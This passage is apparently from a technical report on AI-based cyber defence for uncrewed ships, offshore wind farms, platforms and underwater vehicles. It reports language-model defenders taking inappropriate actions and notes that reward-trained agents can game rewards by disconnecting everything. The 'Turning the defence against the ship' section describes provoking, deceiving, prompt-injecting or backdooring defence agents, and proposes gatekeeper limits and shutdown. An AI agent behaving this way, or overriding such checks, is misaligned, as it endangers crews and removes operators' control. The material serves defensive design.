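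| 0% | 0.50 | Almost none | 50.0 |

Wilson and colleagues report that the agents won over 97.5% of episodes when 75% of alerts arrived, but this treats the mean outcome, which counts a draw as half a win, as a win rate. A mean of 0.977 corresponds to a win rate of 95.4% if the remaining episodes were all draws, or 97.7% if they were all losses.

With no alerts, the agents drew nearly every episode, meaning they kept the attacker away from the critical equipment but did not defeat it. On a real ship, a draw could mean that the engine is still running but half the consoles are cut off. That might be a good result if an operator can take over an hour later, but it would be a poor one if the ship needed those consoles to avoid a collision. The simulation does not include the ship's surroundings, so it does not test for this.

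### Missing and false alerts

In IPMSRL, an alert goes off only when a computer is infected or the attacker is trying to infect it. The experiment therefore covers missed alerts but not false ones, and an agent trained this way doesn't learn that alerts can be false. At sea, most alerts are likely to be false. The single detector in the earlier example raised 3,154 false alarms a year. If an agent contained a computer for ten minutes each time, then even with no attacks the ship would lose about 526 hours of computer use a year, or 22 days.

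*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a simulated training challenge in which five agents each defend part of a network. Some of the alerts they receive are false, and some attacks trigger no alert. The agents' reward depends partly on whether ordinary users can still reach the services they need.

Even 75% may be optimistic for the share of attacks that raise an alert. Oesch and colleagues changed a widely used office-network simulation so that the defender no longer saw everything the attacker did. They considered it realistic to detect 50% of the user accounts an attacker adds, 15% of the programs it starts and 5% of the sessions it opens. The agent's performance depended heavily on these rates. Detection should be easier on a ship's more regular control network, but an owner should measure the rate there before relying on the better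 results in the table.

### Tests on real equipment

Madsen, Grov and colleagues in Norway tried an agent on a real vehicle in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024). They used a Milrem THeMIS, a tracked ground vehicle of a type in service in Ukraine. They assumed that an attacker had tampered with a component before delivery and that other software detected every attack. The attacks switched the brake, the generator or the high-voltage system on or off. A harder version, tested in simulation, added false data about heading, noise and the planned path.

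The agent earned one point for each step in which the vehicle was moving and another for leaving it alone. It lost ten points for interfering with a moving vehicle. When the vehicle stood still, the agent lost one point, and another if it did nothing about it. The vehicle's arrival added 50 points, and running out of time subtracted ten.

The ten-point penalty is a sensible way to teach restraint. The rest of the scheme would need changing for a ship, because a moving ship may be heading for a reef, and stopping is sometimes the right response.

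In the simplest simulation, the route took at least 800 steps and the agents were allowed 1,800. They used an average of 1,587 to 1,760, depending on the training method and the number of components, so attacks and repairs roughly doubled the journey time. Each average comes from only three test runs.

The team then tested the agents on the real vehicle for two days. The agents' commands reached the vehicle and restored its components, but it kept speeding up and braking sharply as attacks and repairs alternated. It also took longer to start moving than it had in simulation. Madsen and colleagues did not measure how often the vehicle completed its mission. Their test shows that an agent trained in a simple simulation can operate real machinery, but not that it can defend that machinery well. Repeated stopping and starting would be worse at sea, because a large diesel engine that starts on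 compressed air stores only enough air for a limited number of starting attempts.

The British programme also moved beyond simulation. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that BMT was installing its agents on a government test system that closely represents the machinery controls of a Royal Navy ship. Three months later Frazer-Nash announced a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military control system, probably as part of the same project, but gave no results. The newsletter also describes a field trial in which a "cyber first aid" agent was connected to a drone's systems.

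No one appears to have published a trial of a cyber defence agent on a ship at sea. In 2024 Oesch and colleagues wrote that such agents were not yet in practical use on any network. On its product page, *IPMSRL*, BMT describes its simulation as a tool for early-stage prototyping. An owner who buys an agent today would therefore be among the first to see how one behaves on a real voyage.

### What to reward

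An agent learns to do whatever its designers reward, including things they did not intend. If it earns points only for having no infected computers, it could learn to disconnect every computer on the ship. Designers have usually tried to prevent this by penalising each kind of damage and each disruptive action.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether these elaborate rewards help. They trained each type of agent 25 times and measured how many computers the attacker held at any point during a step, including those the agent cleaned before the step ended. In networks of 2 to 50 computers, the best agents gained a point when no computer was compromised and lost one when all were. On average, the attacker held 2.0 computers against these agents and more than six against agents that lost a point for every compromised computer. Agents that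 lost a point only when every computer was compromised did worst, with the attacker holding an average of 10.3. As they improved, they received that penalty less often, so they had less to learn from.

The simple rewards also did slightly better on average in a more realistic office network. But with the best simple reward, the attacker disrupted the main operational server 0.28 times per episode, about nine times as often as with the standard, more complicated reward (0.03). Bates and colleagues call the increase slight and point out that the attacker gained far less control over other important computers. On a ship, the equivalent of that server might be the steering controller, so a shipowner could reasonably prefer the agent trained with the standard reward, despite its worse average. It would be better still to use a simple reward with the right goal, such as a point for every step in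 which the ship can steer and no computer is compromised.

The order of moves made an even bigger difference. When the attacker always moved first and the defender second, the best agents held the attacker to an average of 0.9 computers. When the order varied, the average rose to 4.5. The second result is more relevant because real attackers don't take turns. The defenders in IPMSRL also act in a set sequence at each step, and nobody has reported how well they do without that sequence.

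### What the training leaves out

In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments met online to compare their experience of building these simulations. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) presents guidelines drawn from that discussion, several of which are directly relevant to ships.

Simulated defenders often receive information that no real detector could supply, such as an exact list of compromised computers. The guidelines call these "magic" observations. An agent for an uncrewed ship should train on the actual output of the ship's detectors, including their delays and mistakes.

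Simulations also need ordinary users, or the agent may learn to stop an attack by blocking everyone. On a ship, these users would include a remote operator changing the route at short notice and an engine maker logging in at night. Both actions look suspicious but may be necessary.

Actions also take different lengths of time. Blocking a connection may take a second, but restarting a controller may take several minutes, during which the ship keeps moving. IPMSRL includes delays that vary with the action and the state of the infection. To train an agent for a real ship, designers would have to convert those delays into seconds and connect the network to a model of the ship's motion. The agent could then learn that restarting the steering controller is harmless in mid-ocean but dangerous in a channel.

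Agents can also fail when the network changes, for example after a refit. According to Frazer-Nash, BMT and the company ADSP tested this on the IPMSRL network and found that one newer training method coped better with unfamiliar tasks than the standard one. Retraining it for the new task could still take more data. For a fleet of nearly identical ships, this means testing the agent on each ship's configuration.

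### Following the operators' priorities

Operators' priorities change during a voyage. In port, they may care most about protecting cargo data, while in a traffic lane they need the steering to keep working. Retraining an agent each time would be slow. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, instead adjust a trained agent while it is running. They combine its policy with a second one that favours the operators' current priority:

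π = (1 − α)π(trained) + απ(priority)

Here π is the probability of choosing a given action, and α sets how much weight the priority policy gets. Suppose the trained policy gives a 40% chance of restarting the navigation computer, and the priority policy gives 2% because the ship is in a narrow channel. With α at 0.5, the combined chance is 21%.

The researchers tested this on simulated office networks of 16 to 61 computers. The original agent, which had no reward for protecting the priority computers, never chose an action that protected them. With α set to 1, the agent almost always did, but it did worse at its original task. Building the priority into the reward worked well on the smallest network but failed on the larger ones.

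They also tried switching α from 0 to 1 only when an attacker had hit one of the priority computers. This avoided a constant loss of performance, but the agent served the priority in only about half of its steps and reacted one step late. If the priority computer controls the rudder, a defence that starts after the attacker has disrupted that computer may be too late.

The formula also has a more basic limitation: it changes the probabilities of actions but doesn't forbid any. The priority policy gives every action at least a small chance, so even with α at 1 the agent could occasionally restart the navigation computer while the ship is in the channel. An owner who wants to rule that out needs a separate limit.

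### Language models as defenders

Large language models can act as cyber defence agents without first being trained on the network, because they already contain a lot of security knowledge. Frazer-Nash reports that ADSP gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a written description of the situation and let it defend BMT's simulated ship network. GPT-4 won 90% of the time. BMT's specially trained agents did better when all or most alerts arrived, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do better than it did.

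In another project, the company Tulpa built a team of language models with different jobs, including detecting attacks, criticising plans and representing ordinary users. The team scored −125 in a simulated network, against −273 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning (closer to zero is better). But it also took unpredictable or inappropriate actions, and Tulpa concluded that this limits the use of such models where mistakes are dangerous. Average scores can hide this problem, because a defender that does well on 99 days and shuts down the steering on the hundredth may still have the best average.

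More recent work tries to check each plan before carrying it out. The system in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) uses a language model to turn a general strategy into commands, then runs them on a virtual copy of the network. This would catch a command that disables the wrong controller, provided the copy matches the ship. If a technician replaces a pump controller and forgets to update the copy, the check could be misleading.

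Model size is becoming less of an obstacle to running these systems on board. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion parameters that reads system logs, estimates what the attacker is doing and revises the estimate when events don't match. On published incident logs, none of them from ships, its responses led to recovery up to 23% faster than those of much larger models. At one byte per parameter, the model would occupy 14 gigabytes, so it could run on a ship without an outside connection.

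Language models can explain their actions in sentences, which an operator can read more easily than a list of probabilities. But the explanation may not be the real reason for the action. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a finding that language models without structured reasoning and software tools still struggled with complex incidents and relied on people. For now, the safest use on an uncrewed ship is probably to let a language model propose a response and have simpler software decide whether the ship may carry it out.

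### When software may act without asking

An owner can decide how much authority to give by comparing two mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of responding when there is no attack, *A* the cost of leaving a real attack unanswered, and *p* the probability that there is an attack. Responding then costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and doing nothing costs *pA*. Responding is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *A*)

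Suppose the agent can isolate one network segment that carries cargo data. Isolating it by mistake does little harm, so *F* is 1, while an intruder who spreads from there could do damage of 20. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If the probability of an intrusion is just above that, the agent should isolate the segment even though it will usually be wrong.

If the response is instead to stop the engine in a traffic lane, other ships may not be able to avoid the stopped ship, so *F* is 30. *A* is still 20, so the threshold is 30/50, or 60%.

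These costs are invented, and the rule makes several assumptions:

- The ship has to choose now, because the time test described earlier leaves no room to ask an operator.
- Responding and doing nothing are the only choices.
- The response stops a real attack completely.
- A correct response has no cost of its own.
- The probability is accurate.

The fourth assumption is wrong for the engine, because stopping in a traffic lane is just as dangerous when the attack is real as when the alarm is false. If the harm from stopping is 30 either way, and the harm from leaving the attack alone is at most 20, the ship should never stop. Stopping makes sense only when the attack threatens more harm than stopping would cause. If an intruder were steering the ship towards a ferry and *A* were 200, the ship should stop once *p* exceeded 30/200, or 15%.

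A response that works only half the time also needs stronger evidence. With the original values of *F* and *A*, the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *A*/2), which is about 9% for the network segment and 75% for the engine.

The probability of an attack is the hardest number to get right. An agent that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often, so the owner should start from the share of past alarms that were real. In the earlier example, when two independent detectors had to agree, one alarm in 48 was real, or about 2%. That is too low to justify even isolating the cargo segment. Suppose the agent then finds a login from an unknown address, which is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times. If this evidence is independent of the alarms, the odds rise from 1:47 to 10:47, a probability of about 18%. The agent may now isolate the segment, but the probability is still far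 too low to justify stopping the engine.

The owner and master should agree on *F* and *A* for each stretch of the voyage before departure. An agent that worked out these costs itself could get them wrong, and an attacker could influence them.

### Actions and who may order them

The table applies the same reasoning to common responses. An action that software can quickly undo suits an agent, because a mistake does not last. The ratings are judgements and depend on the ship.

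| Action | Can the ship undo it? | Worst result if mistaken | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record more data and alert the shore | Yes, at once | Extra work for operators and a busier link | Agent |
| Block an equipment maker's connection | Yes, in seconds | A repair stops halfway | Agent |
| Isolate a segment that the ship does not need for steering or power | Yes, in seconds | Loss of cargo or client data for a time | Agent, with a time limit |
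| Switch to a back-up controller | Usually, in seconds or minutes | The back-up fails or the intruder controls it too | Agent, if the back-up has just passed a test |
| Restart a navigation or machinery controller | Only if it starts again | The ship loses a function until someone boards | Operator, or the agent in open water if the link is down |
| Enter a fallback state | Usually, but it may take hours | The ship stops or turns in a dangerous place | Master or a fixed rule on board |
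| Stop the main engine in traffic | Only if it restarts | Collision or grounding | Master, apart from fixed protection against engine damage |
| Wipe and reinstall a computer | No | A dead computer and lost evidence | People ashore |
| Replace the keys that control the ship | Perhaps not | Nobody can command the ship | Two people ashore |

The four actions in IPMSRL fall into different rows. Containing a cargo computer is easy to undo, while eradicating an infection may mean wiping a disk. An agent could therefore contain an infection by itself and leave cleaning and recovery until the link returns. It would get many draws under BMT's scoring but make fewer irreversible mistakes.

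When operators have to approve an action, they need to know the reason for it. BMT and the company Mind Foundry showed participants the factors behind their agents' decisions. Frazer-Nash reports that participants had trouble with some of the numerical scores and wanted a more general explanation. The explanation mattered most when they disagreed with the agent. An alert should therefore state what action the agent proposes, what the ship will lose and what happens if the operator refuses.

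### Turning the defence against the ship

An agent that can isolate, clean and restart the ship's computers is a valuable target. An attacker can deceive it, take it over or provoke it into doing the damage.

Provoking the agent may require the least access. Suppose an intruder on the cargo network cannot reach the steering but can send suspicious traffic that appears to come from the main steering controller. The agent isolates that controller. The intruder then does the same with the back-up controller, the agent isolates it too, and the ship can no longer steer. The threshold rule does not prevent this because the attack is real, so *p* is close to 1, even though isolating the controllers is what the intruder wants.

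An intruder can also hide an attack by changing network traffic just enough for a detector to classify it as harmless, so that the agent does not respond. Frazer-Nash describes work by the company Intellium AI on a filter that warns the operator and removes such changes before the traffic reaches the detector. Hicks and colleagues mention FARLAND, a training simulation in which the attacker can manipulate what the defender observes. Training against some kinds of deception helps, but others can still mislead the agent. A language model may also follow instructions that an attacker has written into a file name or log entry. Like the recognition models described earlier, an agent may also contain a backdoor from training.

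If an intruder takes over the agent itself, better training is no help. The ship needs limits that the agent cannot change. Hicks and colleagues recommend *masking*, which removes impossible actions from the agent's choices. But a mask inside the agent's own software disappears if an intruder replaces that software. A separate small computer, a *gatekeeper*, should therefore sit between the agent and the equipment, with its own passwords and a short list of fixed rules:

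- Never isolate both the main and back-up equipment for the same function.
- End each isolation after a set time unless a person extends it.
- Limit how many actions the agent can take in an hour.
- Refuse any command that would change the engine's protective devices, the gatekeeper's rules or the record of what the agent has done.

Suppose the gatekeeper allows two isolations an hour, each lasting ten minutes. An intruder who controls the agent can then cut off a segment for at most a third of the time. That is a nuisance on the cargo network but could be serious for a radar, so the limits should differ between segments.

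An attacker can also exploit each limit. Ending an isolation after ten minutes may let a real intruder back in. An attacker could use up the hourly allowance with false alarms and then begin the real attack. The gatekeeper could reserve one action for an alarm from a different detector. It could also follow a fixed rule to enter a fallback state if the allowance runs out while the attack continues. That rule needs care too, since an attacker may be trying to trigger the fallback.

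The master should be able to switch the agent off, but an intruder in the remote operations centre could also do this. So the gatekeeper, the fixed rules and the detectors should keep running when the agent is switched off, and someone outside the centre should receive a message. The ship should be able to complete its fallback without the agent. A tester can check this in harbour by disconnecting the agent halfway through a response, while one computer is still isolated, and seeing whether the ship can steer and reach its fallback state.

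## Wind farms, unattended platforms and underwater vehicles

Unlike a ship, a wind turbine stays in place when it loses contact with shore, and an unattended gas platform can usually make itself safe by closing its valves. Underwater vehicles are harder to supervise than ships because radio and satellite signals hardly penetrate seawater. These differences affect which defences are worth having and what the system should do when those defences fail.

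### How operators run a wind farm

*Attack Surface of Wind Energy Technologies in the United States* (Freeman, Kress-Weitenhagen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical wind farm layout. Each turbine has its own controller, at the top of the tower or in its base, that can run the turbine without instructions from shore. Fibre-optic cables link the turbines to one another and to a substation, where the farm connects to the grid. Designers often join groups of turbines in one undivided network so that a broken cable does not cut any of them off, but this also lets an intruder move from one turbine to the next. Turbine makers often have unrestricted remote access, and some warranties require owners to provide access.

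Offshore wind farms are uncrewed, but technicians visit them often. According to *Cyber Security and Autonomous Systems for the Offshore Wind Environment Report* (Wilson-Nash, 2025), working UK farms average 23 km from shore, and most receive technicians by boat every day. Farms that have consent but are not yet fully running average 65 km, and the furthest is 207 km out. At these distances, technicians are more likely to live on a ship for two weeks at a time.

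Any visitor may bring an infected laptop. Freeman and colleagues recount a case in which a technician accidentally downloaded malware onto a laptop in a hotel and plugged it into a wind farm's network the next day, and the turbines stopped one by one.

Before working on a turbine, technicians switch it to local control so that nobody can restart it remotely. An AI-based defence must not be able to override that switch, because someone may be inside.

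An attacker could wear out a turbine's brakes with repeated sudden stops, change its limits so that it damages itself, or report false output to mislead the grid operator. Some attackers may not need to break in. According to Dagens PS's *Omställningen*, the Dutch security firm Modat reported in October 2026 that anyone could reach 605 wind power systems over the internet. One page had buttons to start and stop a turbine. Most of the systems Modat found were login pages, but it judged that about 181 of the 8,547 exposed wind and solar systems might allow full control.

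### The satellite attack of February 2022

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers used a misconfigured remote-access device to reach the network that managed customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Lab Dookhtegan's later attack on Iranian tankers was similar.

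The German turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts (GW), although it was not the target. Enercon first said, in a statement on Evwind, that the turbines kept running in automatic mode. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output, according to a later statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. But Enercon could no longer see faults, so it asked owners to report them.

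Many of the farms had no back-up link. Viasat said a factory reset could restore the modems, but Enercon's technicians still had to replace hardware in the turbines. They reconnected some farms over mobile networks instead. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, more than 95% of the turbines were back online.

Continuing to run was the right fallback for a turbine. If every turbine had stopped when its link failed, the attack could have removed up to 10 GW from the grid at once.

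### The Polish attack of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at the normally unstaffed grid substations of at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, found that every site had a FortiGate firewall, the same make involved in the tanker intrusions. Each firewall had a remote login that was open to the internet and required only a password.

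Behind the firewalls, many devices still had their default passwords. At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator, which made the controllers restart endlessly. They also gave other devices unreachable network addresses to slow repairs. In two cases they deleted files from protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults, and the relays could not restart.

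The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but generation continued. The attackers had enough access to interrupt it, although CERT Polska calculated that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. Some operators' computers escaped damage because their default administrator password had been changed, and the attackers tried to break in but failed.

The attackers also used one wind farm to get into a plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route through the farm's mobile router. The router belonged to a private network that the grid operator used to reach its equipment, and devices on that network could contact each other. The attackers began scanning the network on 18 December and found a controller at the heating plant with a default password. On 29 December they shut down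 the plant's steam turbine, though customers kept their heat and electricity. Staff first blamed contractors working on the site, but CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others.

A detector trained on the private network's normal traffic would have had 11 days to flag a wind farm's router scanning other sites. Blocking traffic between the sites would have closed this route of attack without the need for a detector. CERT Polska recommends both measures.

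### What differs offshore

Both attacks hit sites on land. An offshore wind farm normally has a cable to its control room, so an attack on a satellite provider would affect its turbines less. Such an attack could have a greater effect on the uncrewed boats that inspect the turbines, because Wilson-Nash recommends satellite links over the farm's own network for these boats. The advice is still sensible, since a compromised boat then has no direct path to the turbines.

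The bigger difference is the amount of power behind each connection. Enercon's figures work out at four or five turbines and about 8 megawatts (MW) per farm. MarineLink's *Cydome Rolls Out Remote Cybersecurity Tool for Offshore Wind Farms* (2026) cites figures for Europe that work out at about 44 turbines and 250 MW per offshore farm. A single break-in offshore could therefore affect roughly 30 times as much capacity. Even so, losing several farms would not necessarily be a national emergency, according to RUSI's *Offshore Wind and Security in the North Sea*, a summary of a workshop held by the London defence research institute. Participants were more concerned about shared cables, substations and specialist ships, and about slow repairs.

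Suppose an attacker ruins the controllers of 44 turbines of 10 MW each. If technicians can repair two a day and the sea is calm enough on half the days, the last turbine would be out of service for 44 days. Cydome, which sells security software, estimates that a stopped 10 MW turbine loses $15,000 to $30,000 a day. With an average outage of 22 days, the owner would lose about $15 million to $29 million before paying for boats or parts.

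Wilson-Nash expects wind farms installed since 2023 to have several networks, which may be physically separate, while older farms are more likely to have only one. An intruder who gets into an older farm's network through a camera or weather sensor may therefore be able to reach the turbine controls.

### Detecting and responding at a wind farm

In *Enhancing the Cyber Resilience of Offshore Wind*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Knack, Tam and Syn (2024) identify anomaly-based intrusion detection as one of the most promising uses of AI. They also recommend intrusion prevention, which blocks suspicious traffic, and predictive maintenance. They call for better protection of grid connections, control centres and links with suppliers. The Polish attackers targeted grid connections 18 months later.

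The report also recommends more varied designs within a fleet. According to the Alan Turing Institute's summary, the aim is to stop an attack on one turbine from spreading. Varied designs cost more because the owner needs more kinds of spare part and has more software to keep up to date. Dividing the network would usually be a cheaper first step.

Researchers are still building the means to test such defences. Tam (2026), in *AI-Driven Solutions for Decarbonisation*, describes a Plymouth laboratory that opened in 2025, partly to produce data for these defences. It has two desktop training turbines and a replica control system, according to the University of Plymouth's *World first facility enhances the UK's energy and cyber resilience*. Researchers will still need to check the laboratory's results on a full-sized wind farm.

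Unlike a single ship, a wind farm has dozens of similar machines standing in much the same wind, so each turbine's readings can be checked against the others'. Below a turbine's maximum output, its power varies roughly with the cube of the wind speed. If the wind drops from 10 m/s to 8 m/s, output should fall by about half, since 0.8³ is 0.51. If one turbine keeps reporting its old output while the others' output falls, its sensor may be broken or an intruder may be replaying old readings.

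An intruder who controls the wind farm's whole network could falsify every turbine's readings consistently. The owner should therefore compare the turbines' total reported output, minus cable losses, with the grid operator's meter at the substation. Freeman and colleagues note that the grid operator's network at the substation is typically separate from the wind farm's.

Cydome installs its detector remotely on a farm's existing router, which avoids a boat trip that the company says can cost up to $200,000. The attackers in Poland took over the firewalls and wiped them, along with most of the evidence, so a detector on such a device should send its records elsewhere at once. A separate system should raise the alarm if the records stop.

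Software can have more freedom to respond on a wind farm than on a ship. Wrongly stopping one large turbine for an hour endangers nobody and costs $625 to $1,250 at Cydome's rates. Stopping the whole farm is more serious, and an attacker could try to trick the software into doing so. A gatekeeper like the one described for ships could limit how many turbines the software may stop in an hour and allow only gradual stops, which reduce wear on the brakes.

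### Unattended platforms

Many small oil and gas platforms have no permanent crew. Operators control them from a larger platform or from shore, over cable, radio or satellite links. Technicians visit by boat or helicopter, often weeks or months apart. An intruder could halt production to demand a ransom, hide a leak with false readings or let the pressure rise beyond safe limits.

The fallback is emergency shutdown. Normally, hydraulic or air pressure holds the main safety valves open against springs. When the safety system releases that pressure, the springs close the valves and cut the wells off from the pipes. This works even without power or any link to shore. In some emergencies, the system also releases trapped gas through a vent or flare.

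Shutdown is safe but expensive. If a platform earns $300,000 a day and bad weather keeps technicians away for three days, a false alarm that requires a visit before restart costs $900,000. Restarting also carries risks, because as a pipe cools, the gas and water inside can form hydrates, ice-like solids that block it.

This cost affects whether an AI-based defence should be able to order a shutdown. Suppose an attack would cause $50 million of damage if nothing stopped it, and the safety system fails to stop such an attack one time in 100. Relying on the safety system then costs $500,000 on average, which is less than the cost of shutting down early. On cost alone, the AI should not shut the platform down even when it is certain of an attack. If technicians were aboard, their safety would come first.

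The result changes if the intruder can interfere with the safety system. If the system then fails one time in ten, relying on it during a real attack costs an average of $5 million. Shutting down is then cheaper when the probability of an attack exceeds 0.9/5, or 18%. The AI would have to act on much weaker evidence, which would cause many more false shutdowns.

Attackers target protective equipment, as they did with the Polish relays. Freeman and colleagues describe another example, the Industroyer malware used against Ukraine's grid in 2016, which had a component for disabling protection relays.

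The safety system should therefore have its own sensors, controller, wiring and valves, and the AI should run on a different computer. The AI can read the safety system's data through a *data diode*, a device that physically carries data in only one direction. If the owner wants the AI to request shutdowns, a single wire can do the job of an emergency button. The AI must have no way to cancel a shutdown, change a limit or switch off a sensor. An intruder who took over the AI could then stop production, but could not use it to keep the valves open in a fire.

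### Links to underwater vehicles

Wilson-Nash considers the cable to a remotely operated vehicle practically impossible to hack, but an intruder on the support ship can still send commands down it. If the pilot works on land, an intruder in the remote operations centre can also send commands to the vehicle.

An autonomous underwater vehicle has no cable. Its missions last from hours to months, and people might handle it only when they launch and recover it. An attacker might want the vehicle itself, its survey data or a way to damage the equipment it inspects. Wilson-Nash warns that stolen data on the route of a power cable could help someone attack the cable years later.

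Satellite spoofing cannot affect an underwater vehicle during a dive, but it can give the vehicle a false position at the surface, which it then carries into the next dive. If the vehicle's dead reckoning is accurate to 0.5% of the distance travelled, its estimated position should be within about 270 m of its true position after ten hours at 1.5 m/s, a distance of 54 km. If the first satellite position at the surface is 2 km from the estimate, the vehicle should not accept it without another check.

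During the dive, operators can send messages as sound. The time for a question and its answer is

*t* = 2*d*/*c*

where *d* is the distance and *c* the speed of sound in seawater, about 1,500 m/s. Over 10 km this gives 13.3 seconds, plus the time to transmit the data.

At an assumed rate of 1,000 bits per second, a 300-byte alert takes 2.4 seconds to transmit, but a two-megabyte camera image takes nearly four and a half hours. The vehicle therefore has to detect intrusions on board and send only the results. If an operator needs three minutes to choose a response, the vehicle will have moved about 300 m by the time the command arrives.

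Anyone nearby with an underwater loudspeaker can drown out these messages or send false ones. The short authentication tags described for ships suit this link because a 32-byte tag adds only about a quarter of a second, while an ML-DSA signature would add 19 seconds. If the clocks at both ends agree, the vehicle can also check the travel time. A command from a ship 3 km away should arrive after two seconds, so one that arrives much later may be a recording.

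The University of York's *Safe Maritime Autonomous Systems* describes a prototype called NEMO that connects vehicles, seabed sensors and surface buoys in an acoustic network. The network would let operators reach more distant vehicles, but because it carries data, commands and positioning signals together, a compromised buoy could send both false commands and false positions. The project's work on detecting anomalies on the devices themselves is at an early stage. A second phase, due to begin in September 2026, includes a field trial to collect underwater communication data, partly for this research.

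### Surfacing, waiting or returning

A vehicle that suspects an attack and cannot reach its operators has three main fallbacks.

| Fallback | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | It can use satellite links and does not need to know its position. | Ships may hit it, and anyone nearby may take it. |
| Wait underwater | It stays hidden, and operators have time to reach it. | It may drift or run out of power where nobody can find it. |
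| Return | Its owner can inspect it without a search. | An intruder may have altered its navigation, or it may bring malware to its dock. |

In friendly waters, surfacing is usually the best option. Many vehicles can drop a weight and float up even if their motors and main computer have failed. A vehicle rising at 1 m/s from 3,000 m takes 50 minutes to reach the surface, and surfacing may be impossible under ice.

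Near a hostile coast, waiting may be better if the vehicle can rest on the seabed, because hovering in a current of 0.5 m/s would let it drift 1.8 km in an hour. The vehicle also needs a time limit, after which it goes to an agreed meeting place or surfaces. A separate timer that the main computer cannot control should release the weight before the battery runs out.

Returning to the dock makes sense when the link has failed but the vehicle can still confirm its position, for example from known features on the seabed. The dock should treat the vehicle as untrusted and keep it off other networks until someone has checked it.

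### The Wave Glider off Scotland

*It doesn't always go according to plan*, a first-hand account by a former researcher at the Environmental Research Institute in Thurso, shows how little remote pilots can do when someone takes their craft. Just over ten years ago, the institute launched a Wave Glider, a small surface craft powered by waves and sunlight, to measure conditions 10 km off the Scottish coast. Pilots controlled it from California, and the researchers followed its track online.

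Fishermen whose boat had its AIS switched off pulled the craft from the sea because it "looked expensive", damaging the large part that hangs below the float. Everything had looked normal until the craft suddenly sped away. It came ashore about 100 km to the south and continued along a road. The coastguard helped to recover the craft.

Detecting that a fishing boat had picked up the craft needed no AI. If the craft normally moved at 1.5 knots and reported its position every ten minutes, it would cover a quarter of a nautical mile between reports. On a fishing boat making 8 knots, it would cover 1.3 nautical miles. A simple speed threshold would trigger an alarm at the first or second report, but the craft would already be on deck by then.

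Spoofing could produce the same track. The craft was also measuring waves, and those readings should have changed when it left the water, so comparing them with the track would have helped to tell theft from a false position. Neither the track nor the wave readings would have identified the boat, but a camera might have, if it had sent its pictures before anyone covered it or cut the power.

Software could also have limited the damage by erasing survey data and any keys shared with other craft. It should do so only when several signs occur together, such as high speed and no waves, because erasing them by mistake could ruin the mission. The tracker should have its own battery and key so that it keeps working afterwards.

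The researchers could follow the craft only because nobody had removed or jammed its transmitter. At the RUSI workshop, participants reported that jamming and spoofing in the Arabian Gulf and off Taiwan had sometimes cut contact with uncrewed service vessels for days. They also found it unclear which UK authority should respond when an incident offshore threatens no one's life. Owners should therefore decide before launch whom to call and who will recover the craft. Wilson-Nash also cites British guidance to mark uncrewed craft with the operator's name and contact details. An honest finder can then call the operator before lifting the craft out of the water, though the label won't prevent theft.

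## Testing and approving the defences

Because no one is aboard to step in if a defence fails, the builder has to show in advance that it works. The ship's flag state, or a classification society acting for it, then judges the evidence. Under the MASS Code, the ship should be as safe and secure as a conventional one, but IMO sets no numerical pass mark, so the builder and the flag state agree on the criteria for each project.

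### The five approval steps

The Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap. IMO lists the documents due at each one. The last column gives suggestions for what a reviewer should look for in those documents.

| Step | Main documents | Security evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, first risk assessment, list of requirements the ship has to meet | What the ship does without its link, and which functions an attacker could use to cause most harm |
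| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and software, test plan | A score for each attack and a test for each defence |
| Testing | A procedure before each test and a report after it | Results of attack exercises and link failures, including the tests the ship failed |
| Final approval | Final designs, and the case that the ship is as safe as a conventional one | Proof that the installed software is the version the builder tested |
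| Operation | Updated documents after any change | Repeated tests and records of alarms |

The test plan is due at the second step, before the main tests begin. This helps prevent a builder from writing the plan after seeing the results and leaving out the tests that went badly. The plan should cover the ship's fallback states, the security features that protect safety-critical equipment, and inputs that are wrong, unexpected or badly timed, such as false positions and replayed commands.

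A ship may start work before testing ends, because the flag state can issue a provisional certificate for a set period and area once the individual systems have passed their own tests. A customer hiring an uncrewed ship should ask which certificate it has, since a provisional one means testing of the whole ship is unfinished.

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. If a flag state withdraws one of these certificates, it should review the others it has issued to that centre. A centre may run ships under several flags, so after a break-in its owner should inform all the flag states, not only the one whose ship the intruder attacked.

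### One line of a risk assessment

Under the Code, a risk assessment should treat cyber incidents as hazards and consider events that affect several systems at once. The builder chooses the method. IMO suggests several, but most are general safety and risk methods.

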